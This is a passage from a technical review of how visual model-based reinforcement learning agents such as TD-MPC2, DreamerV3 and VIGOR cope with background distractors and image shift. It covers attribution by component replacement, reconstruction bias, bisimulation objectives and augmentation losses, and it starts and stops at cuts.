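None of this shows which component is at fault when the images change. Removing a training loss, as Park and colleagues did, can't show it either, because retraining changes every component at once. Researchers could find out by keeping a trained agent fixed, running it on shifted images, giving one component the input it would have received from a clean image, and measuring how much of the lost return comes back.

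For example, a TD-MPC2 agent might average 900 on clean images of the walker and 300 with a video in the background (both numbers are invented). At every step, the simulator renders the walker's current posture twice, once with each background, and the encoder turns the two images into a clean latent state $z_0$ and a shifted one $\tilde{z}_0$.

Giving $z_0$ to the whole agent must bring the return back to 900, because the image has no other way in. That replacement teaches us nothing new. The useful replacements are partial. The planner rolls out each candidate from both latent states, using the same actions, and then feeds one component from the clean rollout and the others from the shifted one. If $J_c$ is the return when component $c$ gets clean inputs, the share of the loss recovered is

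$$\rho_c = \frac{J_c - J_{\text{shifted}}}{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{shifted}}}.$$

| What gets clean latent states (hypothetical) | Return | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 0% |
| Reward model | 330 | 5% |
| Policy network | 390 | 15% |
| Value function | 660 | 60% |
| Reward model and value function | 780 | 80% |
| Everything | 900 | 100% |

In this example, most of the performance loss comes through the value function. The value function may still be well trained, since its input may describe the wrong posture. But the result would suggest making it tolerant of displaced latent states before working on the reward model.

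Replacing the reward model and value function together recovers 80%, more than the 65% we get by adding their separate effects. The Shapley value is one way to divide this joint gain. It averages what each component adds over every order of replacing them. The reward model adds 5 points if replaced first and 20 if replaced second, an average of 12.5. The value function adds 60 points if replaced first and 75 if replaced second, an average of 67.5.

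The dynamics model needs a different replacement, because both rollouts use it. For each candidate, the simulator can carry out the actions, draw the real result with the video background and pass that image through the encoder. The reward model and value function then still receive shifted latent states, but without any prediction error. If the return rises only from 300 to 330, the dynamics model was mostly passing on the encoder's error. (The same replacement on clean images provides a baseline, since perfect predictions might help there too.)

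Researchers could test the search by borrowing Jia and colleagues' method and treating the plan that the agent chooses on the clean image as the known solution. If this plan scores better from the shifted latent state than every plan the agent tried, the search missed it. If it scores worse, trying more candidates is unlikely to help.

It also helps to run the test in reverse, giving shifted inputs to one component while the rest of the agent sees clean images. Two components may each be able to prevent a bad action. If so, shifting the inputs to only one of them does no harm, and restoring clean inputs to only one is enough to prevent the action.

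To separate the effect of the current image from errors left over from earlier images, DreamerV3 would need a second copy of its encoder and memory that receives clean images and the same actions. The actor could then receive the clean memory with the shifted codes, or the shifted memory with the clean codes.

### The closest experiments

A few studies carry out parts of this test. *TAPDreamer* (2026) put a small pattern designed to mislead the encoder into a robot's view. When it restored the encoder's attention signals to their clean values, the pattern changed the robot's actions much less, although this measures actions and not return. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) attributes a robot's failures to different kinds of image corruption by removing one kind at a time from a learned representation and estimating the change in the risk of failure. An operator could use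 these estimates to decide whether to fix the lighting or clean the lens, but not to decide which part of the agent to retrain.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) swapped the frozen encoder while keeping the planner and the architecture of the dynamics model the same. On degraded images, planning kept working only with encoders trained to predict the latent states of videos. But each encoder had its own newly trained dynamics model, so every swap changed both the encoder and the dynamics model.

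*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also measured returns, but replaced individual time steps instead of components. In one experiment, an agent that won the video game Pong by a full 21 points scored only 15 when the screen went black on 15 of about 1,860 steps. The researchers replaced different combinations of the black frames with normal ones, recomputed the score each time and used Shapley values to divide the loss among the blackouts. Only two blackouts had lowered the score, one of them 64 steps later. A black screen hides the ball, so part of this loss might be unavoidable for any agent, unlike the loss from a recoloured background. The result still suggests that averaging the error over an episode can hide the few steps that cause the loss.

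*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) completely separates the encoder from the dynamics. Its planner uses the true equations of motion to swing up a pole on a cart. The researchers add random noise to either those equations or the encoder and record the reward. However, random noise is a poor approximation of the steady displacement that a new background may cause.

The errors that Li and colleagues injected in their quantization study best show where an error does harm. At the highest strength, errors in the encoder's output reduced C-JEPA's success rate on Push-T from 85.0% to 52.7%. Errors in the dynamics model's output left it at 84.7%, and errors in both gave 52.0%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the encoder errors, which also distorted the encoder's output for the goal image. The two kinds of error may not have been equally large, so this doesn't prove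 that C-JEPA is less sensitive to a bad dynamics model than to a bad encoder.

The same study shows why such a result from one agent may not apply to others. Li and colleagues took the errors of C-JEPA's encoder, rescaled them and added them to the encoder outputs of two other planners, LeWM and DDP-WM. LeWM's success rate on Push-T fell from 85.3% to 30.7%, while DDP-WM's fell only from 88.7% to 87.0%.

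## Does teaching the model to ignore distractors help?

Teaching the model to ignore distractors helps a great deal when the distractors are present during training. There is little evidence that it helps agents that train on clean images and see changed ones only at test time. Most published results are about the first case, but readers can easily mistake them for results about the second.

### What reconstruction costs

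*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) argues that DreamerV3's pixel-by-pixel loss creates a reconstruction bias, in which the encoder favours whatever covers most of the frame.

Their test environment, NoisyShape, shows how little a small object can contribute to the loss. It draws a coloured shape on a 64 × 64 video frame, and the smallest circle covers 129 of the 4,096 pixels. Suppose an untrained model has the same average squared error on circle pixels and background pixels. Drawing the circle perfectly would then lower the loss about as much as reducing the background error by 3.3%. If the latent state has room for only one of these, a small improvement to the background can lower the loss more than drawing the whole circle.

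A plain background doesn't cause this problem. The same floor and sky appear in every training image, so the decoder can store them in its weights and the latent state doesn't need to carry them. When the background is a video, the decoder can't redraw the current frame unless the latent state describes it.

*MuDreamer* reports tests of DreamerV3 on 20 Control Suite tasks with driving videos in the background. In the pictures published for three of these tasks (walker running, finger spinning and quadruped running), DreamerV3 redrew details of the video but lost the agent's body. Its mean return over all 20 tasks was 83.6, not far above the 47.9 for random actions and well below its published mean of 739.6 on the clean tasks. On the ball-in-cup task, where the ball covers only a few pixels, its return was 27.9, slightly below that of random actions.

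### How much DreamerV3 retains

Zhang and colleagues measured what information remains in DreamerV3's latent state as distractors grow more complex. In NoisyShape, two of the four actions step the object's colour forwards or backwards, and the other two step through twelve combinations of shape and size. The object jumps to a random position at every step, whatever the agent does. The rewards are random numbers, so they don't indicate to the model what matters.

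After training the world model, the researchers froze it and trained small networks, called probes, to predict the object's properties from the latent state. They did this both just after the model encoded an image and after a 15-step rollout without new images. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for shape and 33% for size.

| What varies besides the object's colour, shape and size | Shape, after encoding | Shape, after 15 steps | Size, after 15 steps |
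|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position | 99.9% | 67.6% | 92.5% |
| Position and background (random video frames) | 69.4% | 29.0% | 87.5% |
| Position and background (video played in order) | 78.0% | 27.0% | 81.3% |

With a video background, the encoder loses much of the shape information, and almost none remains after the rollout. Colour survives much better, at about 94% or more after 15 steps with either kind of video.

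In the second row, the background is plain white and the encoder captures the shape almost perfectly, but a third of the answers are wrong after the rollout. A large background can't explain these errors. The only irrelevant thing that varies is the position. The latent state must include it so that the decoder can redraw the image, but the dynamics model cannot predict it. Reconstruction may therefore cause a second problem by filling the latent state with details that make rollouts harder.

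A separate probe was trained to identify which of 20 frames was behind the object from DreamerV3's latent state. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, so the latent state clearly contained information about the background.

These probes probably overstate the problem for ordinary tasks, where informative rewards would also train the encoder. But DreamerV3 had informative rewards in the driving-video tests, and they were not enough to solve the problem.

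### Splitting the latent state or masking the image

One remedy keeps reconstruction but gives the distractors a separate place in the latent state. Denoised MDP sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. If $z^+_t$ is the part that matters for the task and $z^-_t$ is the rest, a simplified two-part version of such a loss is

$$-\ln p(x_t \mid z^+_t, z^-_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z^+_t) + \mathrm{KL}^+ + \mathrm{KL}^-.$$

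The model uses both parts to reconstruct the image $x_t$, but only $z^+_t$ to predict the reward $r_t$, and the policy takes only $z^+_t$ as input. The KL terms penalise each part for information that its own dynamics model did not predict. The model can then store the video in $z^-_t$ and keep $z^+_t$ for the walker.

However, this loss still allows $z^+_t$ to describe the video as well. Zhang and colleagues argue that reconstruction pushes the shared encoder to retain everything while the other terms are meant to sort it, so success depends on balancing the two carefully. In their tests, Denoised MDP did worse than plain DreamerV3 under both kinds of video background. They used its recommended settings, so more tuning might have helped.

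AD3 also separates the task from the distractors. It infers hidden "actions" that would explain how the distractors move and uses them to train a separate model of the distractors. It is designed for distractors that look like the agent being controlled, such as a second walker moving in the background.

Segmentation targets change the picture that the decoder has to draw. Let $m_t$ be a mask that is 1 on the robot and the objects it needs, and 0 everywhere else. In the simplest version the reconstruction loss becomes

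$$\|\hat{x}_t - m_t \odot x_t\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the redrawn image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Every background pixel now has the same target, black, so describing the video no longer lowers the loss. The mask has to come from the simulator or from a separate segmentation model, and someone must decide which objects matter. Policy-Shaped Prediction makes that decision automatically by giving more weight to the parts of the image that most affect the policy's actions. An early policy that overlooks something important could then give it too little weight.

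### Dropping reconstruction

The agent presented in *MuDreamer* builds on DreamerV3 but learns its latent states without redrawing the image. Its prediction loss is

$$-\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(R^\lambda_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(a_{t-1} \mid \mathrm{enc}(x_t), h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}).$$

The first two terms predict the reward and whether the episode continues, as in DreamerV3. The third predicts $R^\lambda_t$, an estimate of the future return. The last predicts which action led from the previous latent state to the current image, so the encoder has to register what the agent's movements changed. A video playing behind the walker doesn't help with any of these predictions.

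MuDreamer's world model also keeps DreamerV3's two KL terms, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. It uses batch normalisation, which rescales features using their spread across a batch of images, to stop the encoder from giving nearly the same output for every image. Removing batch normalisation lowered the mean return on the clean Control Suite from 784.7 to 689.5, and removing both the value and action predictions lowered it to 505.4.

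With driving videos in the background, MuDreamer averaged 517.0, compared with 83.6 for DreamerV3, and it scored 904.5 on the ball-catching task. To see what information the latent state contained, the researchers trained a decoder that could not influence it. The decoder's reconstructions showed the agent's body correctly against a blurred or single-coloured background.

MuDreamer's return was still about a third lower with the videos than without them. Its score on keeping a one-legged hopper upright fell from 883.9 to 5.4, and its score on a pole-swinging task with sparse rewards fell from 582.0 to zero. In the pole task the agent gets no reward until the pole is nearly upright, so at first it can learn very little from the rewards about which parts of the image matter.

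RePo also avoids reconstruction. It trains the latent state to predict rewards and limits how far the posterior, which uses the current image, can differ from the prior, which doesn't. Encoding unpredictable details uses up some of the allowed difference without improving the reward prediction.

### Grouping states by reward and transition

Two images of the walker in the same posture and at the same speed should lead to the same behaviour, whatever is playing behind it. Bisimulation makes this idea exact. It places two histories $H$ and $H'$ (everything the agent has observed and done so far) in the same group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

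$$R(H, a) = R(H', a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid H, a) = P(G \mid H', a).$$

Histories in the same group must give the same distribution of rewards and the same chance of moving into each group at the next step, so an agent loses nothing by treating them as one state.

HRSSM approximates this within DreamerV3. It hides blocks of the video during training, drops pixel reconstruction, and makes latent states similar when their rewards and transitions are similar. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, introduced another method, VIBES, which maximises

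$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\ln \frac{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{q(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x_{<t}, a_{<t})} + \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t)\right].$$

The first term compares two predictions of the next latent state. The dynamics model $p$ uses only the previous latent state and action, while a second network $q$, the adversary, also uses all the earlier images. If the encoder has discarded something that affects the next latent state, the adversary can recover it from those images and predict better, which lowers the score. With the best possible adversary, this term is at most zero on average, and it reaches zero only when the earlier images don't improve the prediction. The second term is higher when the reward is predicted more accurately.

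This objective alone doesn't remove distractors. A grouping that puts every history in its own group also satisfies the definition of bisimulation, because it never treats two different situations as one. Freed and colleagues say that their theorems don't imply that the encoder discards distractors. The pressure to discard them comes from a limit on how much information the latent state can carry. That state is a 50-number vector whose mean has length 1, and they add a fixed amount of noise to it.

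VIBES was tested on the Distracting Control Suite, which adds background videos, changing body colours and a moving camera to six familiar tasks. The tests used the easy level with all three distractors at once, and training ran for 500,000 steps with five seeds.

| Agent | Mean return, six tasks |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM | 599 |
| VIBES with pixel reconstruction instead | 417 |
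| DreamerV3 | 277 |

The version with reconstruction is the most useful comparison because it has the same architecture as VIBES. Changing the objective adds 284 points. About a third of that comes from the adversary, and most of the rest comes from no longer reconstructing the image. The version with reconstruction also beats DreamerV3 by 140 points, so the architecture, including its limited latent state, may help too.

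The results vary by task. VIBES scored 930 on reaching a target, compared with 598 for HRSSM and 332 for DreamerV3. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on what the agent controls and so neglect the target, which the agent's actions never move. On walking, however, VIBES scored 574, while a version with reconstruction scored 639. The researchers leave open why reconstruction sometimes remains competitive.

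### Routing by attention

STARWM, Zhang and colleagues' method, keeps reconstruction but controls which parts of the image reach the dynamics model. The encoder divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid of features. Four learned attention maps select cells from this grid, and only the selected features enter DreamerV3's memory and codes. A separate background network encodes the rest so that the decoder can still redraw the full image, but rollouts don't use this background encoding.

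The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}}.$$

The first term contains the usual losses for the image, reward, continuation and dynamics. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ trains the attention to find features that let a network work out the agent's last action. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}$ favours features that stay similar from one image to the next but differ from those of randomly chosen images. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}}$ limits how much the background network can store. Stop-gradients prevent the image loss from changing the attention maps, which would otherwise spread over the background. When the researchers removed the stop-gradients, the return on the walking task with shuffled video frames fell from 873 to 181.

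In NoisyShape, the probes could read the shape from STARWM's latent state 99.6% of the time after 15 steps with random video frames, compared with 29.0% for DreamerV3. They could identify the background frame no better than by guessing. STARWM also dropped the object's position when it was random but kept it when the object moved along a predictable path, so the method doesn't discard all spatial information.

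The returns that Zhang and colleagues list for six Control Suite tasks give more mixed results when averaged. R2-Dreamer is a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, and STARWM-R is STARWM with an added term that trains the attention to predict rewards.

| Agent | Video in order | Video frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 165 | 247 |
| Denoised MDP | 96 | 109 |
| R2-Dreamer | 574 | 140 |
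| STARWM | 437 | 472 |
| STARWM-R | 538 | 542 |

(Agents trained for three million steps with ordered video and one million with shuffled frames, so the columns are not directly comparable. On clean images, DreamerV3 averaged 826 and STARWM 794.)

R2-Dreamer performs best when the video plays in order, but its performance collapses when the frames are out of order. A method that looks robust to one kind of video may therefore depend on how that video changes over time. STARWM has a milder form of the same problem, because an ordered video also changes little from one image to the next, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}$ can draw the model's attention to the video.

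The attention may also miss things that matter but that the agent's actions don't directly affect. In a separate test, where the agent had to reach a fixed target in front of an ordered video, STARWM scored 391 while plain DreamerV3 scored 881. Adding the reward term raised STARWM's score to 789. It also roughly tripled STARWM's returns on catching a ball, to about 300, still far below the 948 it achieved on clean images.

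### Familiar clutter and new clutter

All these agents trained with distractors present. The toy encoder from earlier, $s + w(b-1)$, shows why that matters. If the background brightness $b$ is fixed at 1 in training, the encoder outputs the agent's position $s$ whatever $w$ is, so even a perfect score on a bisimulation objective doesn't determine $w$.

If half the training episodes have a brightness of 3, the encoder outputs $s + 2w$ for those episodes, so the same latent state can stand for two positions with different rewards. The reward loss then penalises any nonzero $w$, so adding a second background is enough to correct this encoder.

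A more flexible encoder could still fail at a new brightness. For example, $s + w(b-1)(b-3)$ equals $s$ at both training brightnesses, but at $b = 5$ it equals $s + 8w$, which is an error of one full step if $w$ is 0.125. Training on more backgrounds rules out more faulty encoders, but success on the training backgrounds never guarantees success on a new one.

HRSSM and DreamerV3 allow a rough comparison of the two situations, because researchers have tested both agents in each. Freed and colleagues trained them with distractors, whereas Park and colleagues trained them on clean images and tested them zero-shot. Five tasks appear in both studies:

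| Task | HRSSM, trained with distractors | DreamerV3, trained with distractors | HRSSM, trained on clean images | DreamerV3, trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | 651 | 339 | 658 | 734 |
| Cheetah running | 454 | 309 | 324 | 364 |
| Finger spinning | 688 | 33 | 735 | 268 |
| Reaching | 598 | 332 | 571 | 759 |
| Walking | 611 | 547 | 775 | 796 |
| Mean | 600 | 312 | 613 | 584 |

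When trained with distractors, HRSSM scores higher than DreamerV3 on all five tasks, by 288 points on average. When trained without them, its average lead is only 29 points, and that lead comes entirely from finger spinning, because DreamerV3 scores higher on the other four tasks.

The two halves of the table differ in more than the training images. Freed and colleagues apply three distractors at once and train for 500,000 steps, while Park and colleagues apply one shift at a time and train for longer. The image sizes also differ, and the DreamerV3 models may too. Scores therefore can't be compared across the two halves, but the reversal in the two agents' ranking on four of the five tasks is still striking.

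HRSSM's lead over DreamerV3 is just as small across all six of Park and colleagues' Control Suite tasks (663 against 635). On Robosuite, which HRSSM never learned well, it scores 45 to DreamerV3's 64. Neither result suggests that HRSSM's large advantage with familiar distractors carries over to agents trained without them.

Some tests fall between these two situations. Freed and colleagues trained with four background videos and tested with four others, and *MuDreamer* also reports results on videos held back from training. These agents did more than memorise particular clips, but they had trained with moving backgrounds, and the new videos were of the same general kind.

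Zhang and colleagues describe a single pool of 100 video clips for their main tests and mention no separate set for evaluation. STARWM's high returns show that it can learn while the background video changes, which is harder than learning against a plain background. Testing it on unseen videos would be a stronger test of generalisation.

An agent may not need to filter out backgrounds it saw in training. Freed and colleagues also tested two robot-arm tasks in front of 88 real indoor scenes, with the same scenes in training and testing and one fixed scene per episode. A DreamerV3 model with about 10.5 million parameters scored 607 on lifting a cube and 851 on turning a tap, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES, and neither difference was statistically significant. Published scores for HRSSM, RePo and Denoised MDP on these tasks are all below 300. A DreamerV3 model with only 0.7 million parameters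 scored 435 and 105, which fits the idea that reconstruction does the most harm when the model has little spare capacity.

The larger DreamerV3 had not learned to ignore the scenes. For each image from the cube task, the researchers found the five images from other episodes with the most similar latent states. With DreamerV3, 41% of these neighbours showed the same scene, against 8% with VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 could therefore do the task well even though its latent state depended heavily on the background. The score doesn't measure this dependence, because every test scene is one of the 88. Testing both agents in new scenes would show whether the dependence hurts DreamerV3 and whether VIBES benefits from depending less on the background.

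## Do image augmentation and consistency losses help?

Developers who have only clean images to train on can add clutter through augmentation, which alters the recorded images during training. A consistency loss then penalises the agent when an image and its altered copy lead to different latent states. Together they help a good deal in zero-shot tests. When Park and colleagues added both to TD-MPC2, its mean return under shift rose by 30% on the Control Suite and more than tripled on Robosuite. It is less clear which part of the agent they fix, or how far the benefit extends to changes that look nothing like the augmentation.

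### When strong augmentation backfires

The strong augmentation in most of this work is random overlay, which blends an unrelated photograph $\tilde{x}$ into the image $x$:

$$x' = (1-\delta)\,x + \delta\,\tilde{x}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, every pixel becomes the average of the scene and the photograph. The blend covers the walker as well as the sky, so it also halves the walker's contrast.

The simplest plan is to alter every training image this way. Park and colleagues tried it in a variant of VIGOR, their version of TD-MPC2, on two tasks from each benchmark. These are the mean returns under shift, with the percentage of full VIGOR's score in brackets:

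| Augmentation | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Weak only, on every image | 690.2 (83%) | 113.4 (47%) |
| Strong only, on every image | 399.4 (48%) | 148.6 (62%) |
| Weak, then strong, on every image | 516.0 (62%) | 188.6 (79%) |
| Half the batch weak, half weak then strong (VIGOR) | 822.5 | 238.3 |

On the Control Suite, strong augmentation of every image did far worse than weak augmentation. The standard deviation of its scores was 412, larger than their mean, so the agent did well in some cases and failed completely in others. On Robosuite, however, weak augmentation did worst.

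Park and colleagues attribute the Control Suite result to errors that compound through rollouts and destabilise learning. Rollouts may contribute, but model-free agents have similar trouble without them. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) traced the trouble to how a value function learns. Its training target includes its own estimate for the next image. If a random augmentation alters that image, the target varies between updates even though nothing in the task has changed. The network also struggles to fit such varied images, and its errors on them can dominate the updates and worsen its estimates for clean images.

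Their remedy, SVEA, trains the value function $Q$ on both versions of the current image:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(x_t, a_t) - q_t\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(x'_t, a_t) - q_t\big)^2.$$

The target $q_t$ always comes from the next image without strong augmentation, and the policy never trains on strongly altered images. They tested this on a simulated robot arm with random convolution, an augmentation that passes the image through a filter with random weights. It changes colours and textures but mostly keeps shapes. The new scenes had different colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions:

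| Training | Reaching, training scene | Reaching, new scenes | Pushing, training scene | Pushing, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak augmentation only | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| Random convolution on every image | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| Random convolution with SVEA | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

In the reaching task, applying convolution to every image made the agent perform worse in training but better in new scenes. In the pushing task, the agent barely learned to push, so it had little skill to use in new scenes. The same trade-off might explain why Park and colleagues got conflicting results on their two benchmarks. On Robosuite, an agent with only weak augmentation loses so much performance when the images change that even a badly trained agent can beat it if it tolerates those changes better.

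The problem also appears in much larger models. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026) fine-tunes two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with PPO. Both build on pre-trained vision-language models, and neither uses a dynamics model here. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 78.8% of attempts at the training tasks. When the policy and the value function both received overlaid images during updates, success fell to 0.8%. When only the value function received them, success on the training tasks rose to 98.0%, and success in altered scenes reached 81.7%, compared with 73.9% after fine-tuning without augmentation. Strong augmentation can therefore ruin training even without rollouts in latent space.

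### Contrastive losses

An earlier world-model agent, Dr. G, already combined augmentation with losses on the latent state. Ha, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Dream to Generalize*, took the first version of Dreamer and replaced its image reconstruction with contrastive losses. For each image $i$ in a batch, one encoder produces a latent state $z^s_i$ from a strongly augmented view, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces $z^w_i$ from a weakly augmented view. The loss is

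$$-\ln \frac{\exp(z_i^{w\top} W z_i^s)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i^{w\top} W z_j^s)},$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. It is low when $z^w_i$ matches the strong view of the same image better than it matches the strong views of other images. The overlaid photographs don't help with this matching, because they appear in only one of the two views, but the position of the body does.

A similar contrastive loss matches the dynamics model's predictions with the encoder's outputs, both based on strongly augmented images. Another loss trains the model to infer the agent's action from two successive predicted states. Without the contrastive loss on predictions, the agent performed very poorly. Ha and colleagues say this loss is essential for training the world model without reconstruction.

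After training on clean images, Dr. G had a mean return of 509 on six Control Suite tasks with hard video backgrounds. Dreamer averaged 52, and SODA, the best of the model-free agents tested on all six tasks, averaged 244. On Robosuite's door task, Dr. G scored 465, 381 and 307 at the easy, hard and extreme levels. When Park and colleagues ran it on a door task with the same three levels, it averaged 13.

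The two studies may have used different scenes, rewards or training budgets, but a gap that large makes Dr. G's low rank in Park and colleagues' comparison hard to interpret. It also weakens the suggestion, based on those scores, that augmentation helps less when an agent has a world model.

In *ReCoRe*, Poudel, Pandya and colleagues trained agents to navigate to a given point in five simulated homes, then tested them in three others with new textures, so both the layout and the appearance changed. Their world model builds on DreamerV2 and combines a contrastive loss with depth prediction, which estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel. A new wall colour doesn't change the depth, so every augmented view of a scene has the same correct answer. The true depth comes from outside the model and is needed only during training.

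| Agent | Success in new homes |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 1.5% |
| DreamerV2 with augmentation | 13.0% |
| ReCoRe without depth prediction | 0.8% |
| ReCoRe with image reconstruction instead of depth | 19.2% |
| ReCoRe without the contrastive loss, with augmentation | 22.1% |
| ReCoRe | 59.7% |

Adding the contrastive loss raised success from 22.1% to 59.7% when the model also predicted depth, but was useless otherwise. Poudel and colleagues attribute the failure to feature collapse, in which the encoder stops making useful distinctions because no other loss gives it the right signal. Dr. G avoided this without depth or reconstruction, but on much simpler scenes and with extra losses for its dynamics model.

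### One training segment in VIGOR

VIGOR uses no contrastive losses and keeps TD-MPC2's planner. It changes how the images enter training, replaces TD-MPC2's latent consistency loss and adds a loss on the encoder. Take a training segment with images $x_0$ to $x_3$ and actions $a_0$ to $a_2$, from a batch of 256:

1. VIGOR randomly splits the batch into two halves, and this segment lands in the half for strong augmentation. VIGOR shifts $x_0$ by up to four pixels and then blends in a photograph, which gives $x_0^{ws}$. It only shifts the first images in the other half.
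2. The encoder turns the result into a latent state, $\hat{z}_0 = \mathrm{enc}(x_0^{ws})$.
3. The dynamics model rolls forward with the recorded actions, $\hat{z}_{t+1} = d(\hat{z}_t, a_t)$.
4. The dynamics-level loss compares each prediction with the encoding of a weakly augmented later image, $x_{t+1}^w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}} = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{enc}(x_{t+1}^w))\|^2.$$

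5. The encoder-level loss compares the two views of each image directly, after scaling both encodings to length 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ES}} = \left\|\frac{\mathrm{enc}(x_t^{ws})}{\|\mathrm{enc}(x_t^{ws})\|} - \frac{\mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t^{w}))}{\|\mathrm{enc}(x_t^{w})\|}\right\|^2.$$

The encoder-level loss equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two encodings, so it ignores any difference in their lengths. The reward and value losses are unchanged from TD-MPC2 and use the same rollout, so they also train the agent to predict rewards from a blended starting image.

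The toy encoder $s + w(b-1)$, where $s$ is the agent's position and $b$ is the background brightness, shows what the weakly augmented target adds. Suppose the agent is at 4 and moves by 1, and the overlay raises the brightness from 1 to 3. The encoder outputs $4 + 2w$, and the dynamics model correctly adds 1 to get $5 + 2w$. If the next image were equally bright, its encoding would also be $5 + 2w$, so an ordinary consistency loss would be zero for any $w$. VIGOR's target comes from an image with the original brightness and equals 5. The loss is then $4w^2$, which is zero only when $w = 0$ and the encoding doesn't depend on brightness.

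A real agent's latent state has 512 numbers, so its dynamics model might also lower the dynamics-level loss by learning to recognise the effect of a photograph and remove it in its first prediction. The later predictions would be right, but $\hat{z}_0$ would still be wrong, and the encoder-level loss penalises that error. This explanation fits the scattered starting points in Park and colleagues' plots of VIGOR without the encoder-level loss.

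### Scores under shift

Park and colleagues also built a DreamerV3 version. They tested both versions under the same conditions as the eight existing agents, of which the model-free SRM had the best averages:

| Agent | Control Suite mean | Robosuite mean | Door | Lifting | Nut assembly | Peg-in-hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 25.5 | 10.2 | 239.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 157.4 |
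| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 | 143.9 | 35.4 | 15.5 | 332.6 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 | 35.0 | 23.7 | 3.4 | 195.2 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 767.8 | 98.1 | 175.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 192.0 |

The improvement over plain TD-MPC2 is large on both benchmarks. The lead over SRM on the Control Suite is only 3.4%, though the confidence intervals don't overlap. On pole swing-up the two agents score almost the same, at 746.0 and 745.7.

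On Robosuite, the lead over SRM is 44% by the mean but only 16% by the interquartile mean (58.7 against 50.5, with overlapping intervals). Nearly 60% of the difference in means comes from peg-in-hole, where even poor agents score well over 100.

Robosuite returns remain low for every method. VIGOR's returns of 35.4 on lifting and 15.5 on nut assembly are totals over 500 steps, so a robot with the best score in the table could still fail most of the time. VIGOR's returns on the door task vary widely, with a mean of 144 and a standard deviation of 202.

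VIGOR gains this robustness without needing much more experience. After 100,000 gradient steps on the Control Suite, its normalised score on clean images was about 0.78, just below TD-MPC2's. The extra image processing makes training slower in real time, and over the first 24 hours VIGOR's normalised score averaged 0.17 below TD-MPC2's.

### What removing a loss can tell us

Park and colleagues retrained VIGOR without each loss, on the same four tasks as in their augmentation test:

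| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Without the encoder-level loss | 770.2 (93%) | 211.0 (88%) |
| Without the dynamics-level loss | 734.3 (89%) | 111.1 (46%) |
| Without either loss | 626.5 (76%) | 79.2 (33%) |

Both losses help, but the dynamics-level loss helps far more on Robosuite. Park and colleagues conclude that aligning the encoder's outputs is not enough, because the dynamics model can still amplify any remaining differences.

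The mean returns in the bottom row, 626.5 and 79.2, are exactly those of plain TD-MPC2 on the same tasks. The version "without either loss" appears to be plain TD-MPC2, which has no strong augmentation. If so, the table is missing an agent that trains on the half-and-half batches with neither new loss. That agent would show how much of the gain comes from training on blended images alone.

The larger effect of the dynamics-level loss doesn't show that the dynamics model caused the failure, because the loss updates the encoder as well as the dynamics model. Its stop-gradient fixes only the target, so gradients still pass back through the rollout to the encoding of the blended image. In the toy example, the dynamics-level loss corrected the encoder even though the dynamics model was perfect from the start.

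Model-free agents can use such a loss too. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an encoder partly by predicting the next latent state and the reward from augmented images. Their agent, SCPL, scored 14% higher on average than earlier methods on hard video backgrounds, but it also has losses that keep its values and actions consistent, so the prediction loss accounts for only part of the gain. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similarly using a dynamics loss to train an encoder for any reinforcement learning algorithm. In these agents, the loss can improve control only by changing the encoder's output, because the agents never roll out the dynamics model to choose an action.

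Measuring the distance between clean and shifted rollouts at each step, in both VIGOR and TD-MPC2, would show what VIGOR improves. If the distance is already much smaller in VIGOR before the first prediction, better encoding explains at least part of the gain.

### The DreamerV3 version

DreamerV3 has no single latent prediction to compare with a target vector, so Park and colleagues changed its two KL terms instead. Let $q^w$ be the posterior from the weakly augmented images, and let $q^m$ and $p^m$ be the posterior and prior from the half-and-half batch. The new terms are

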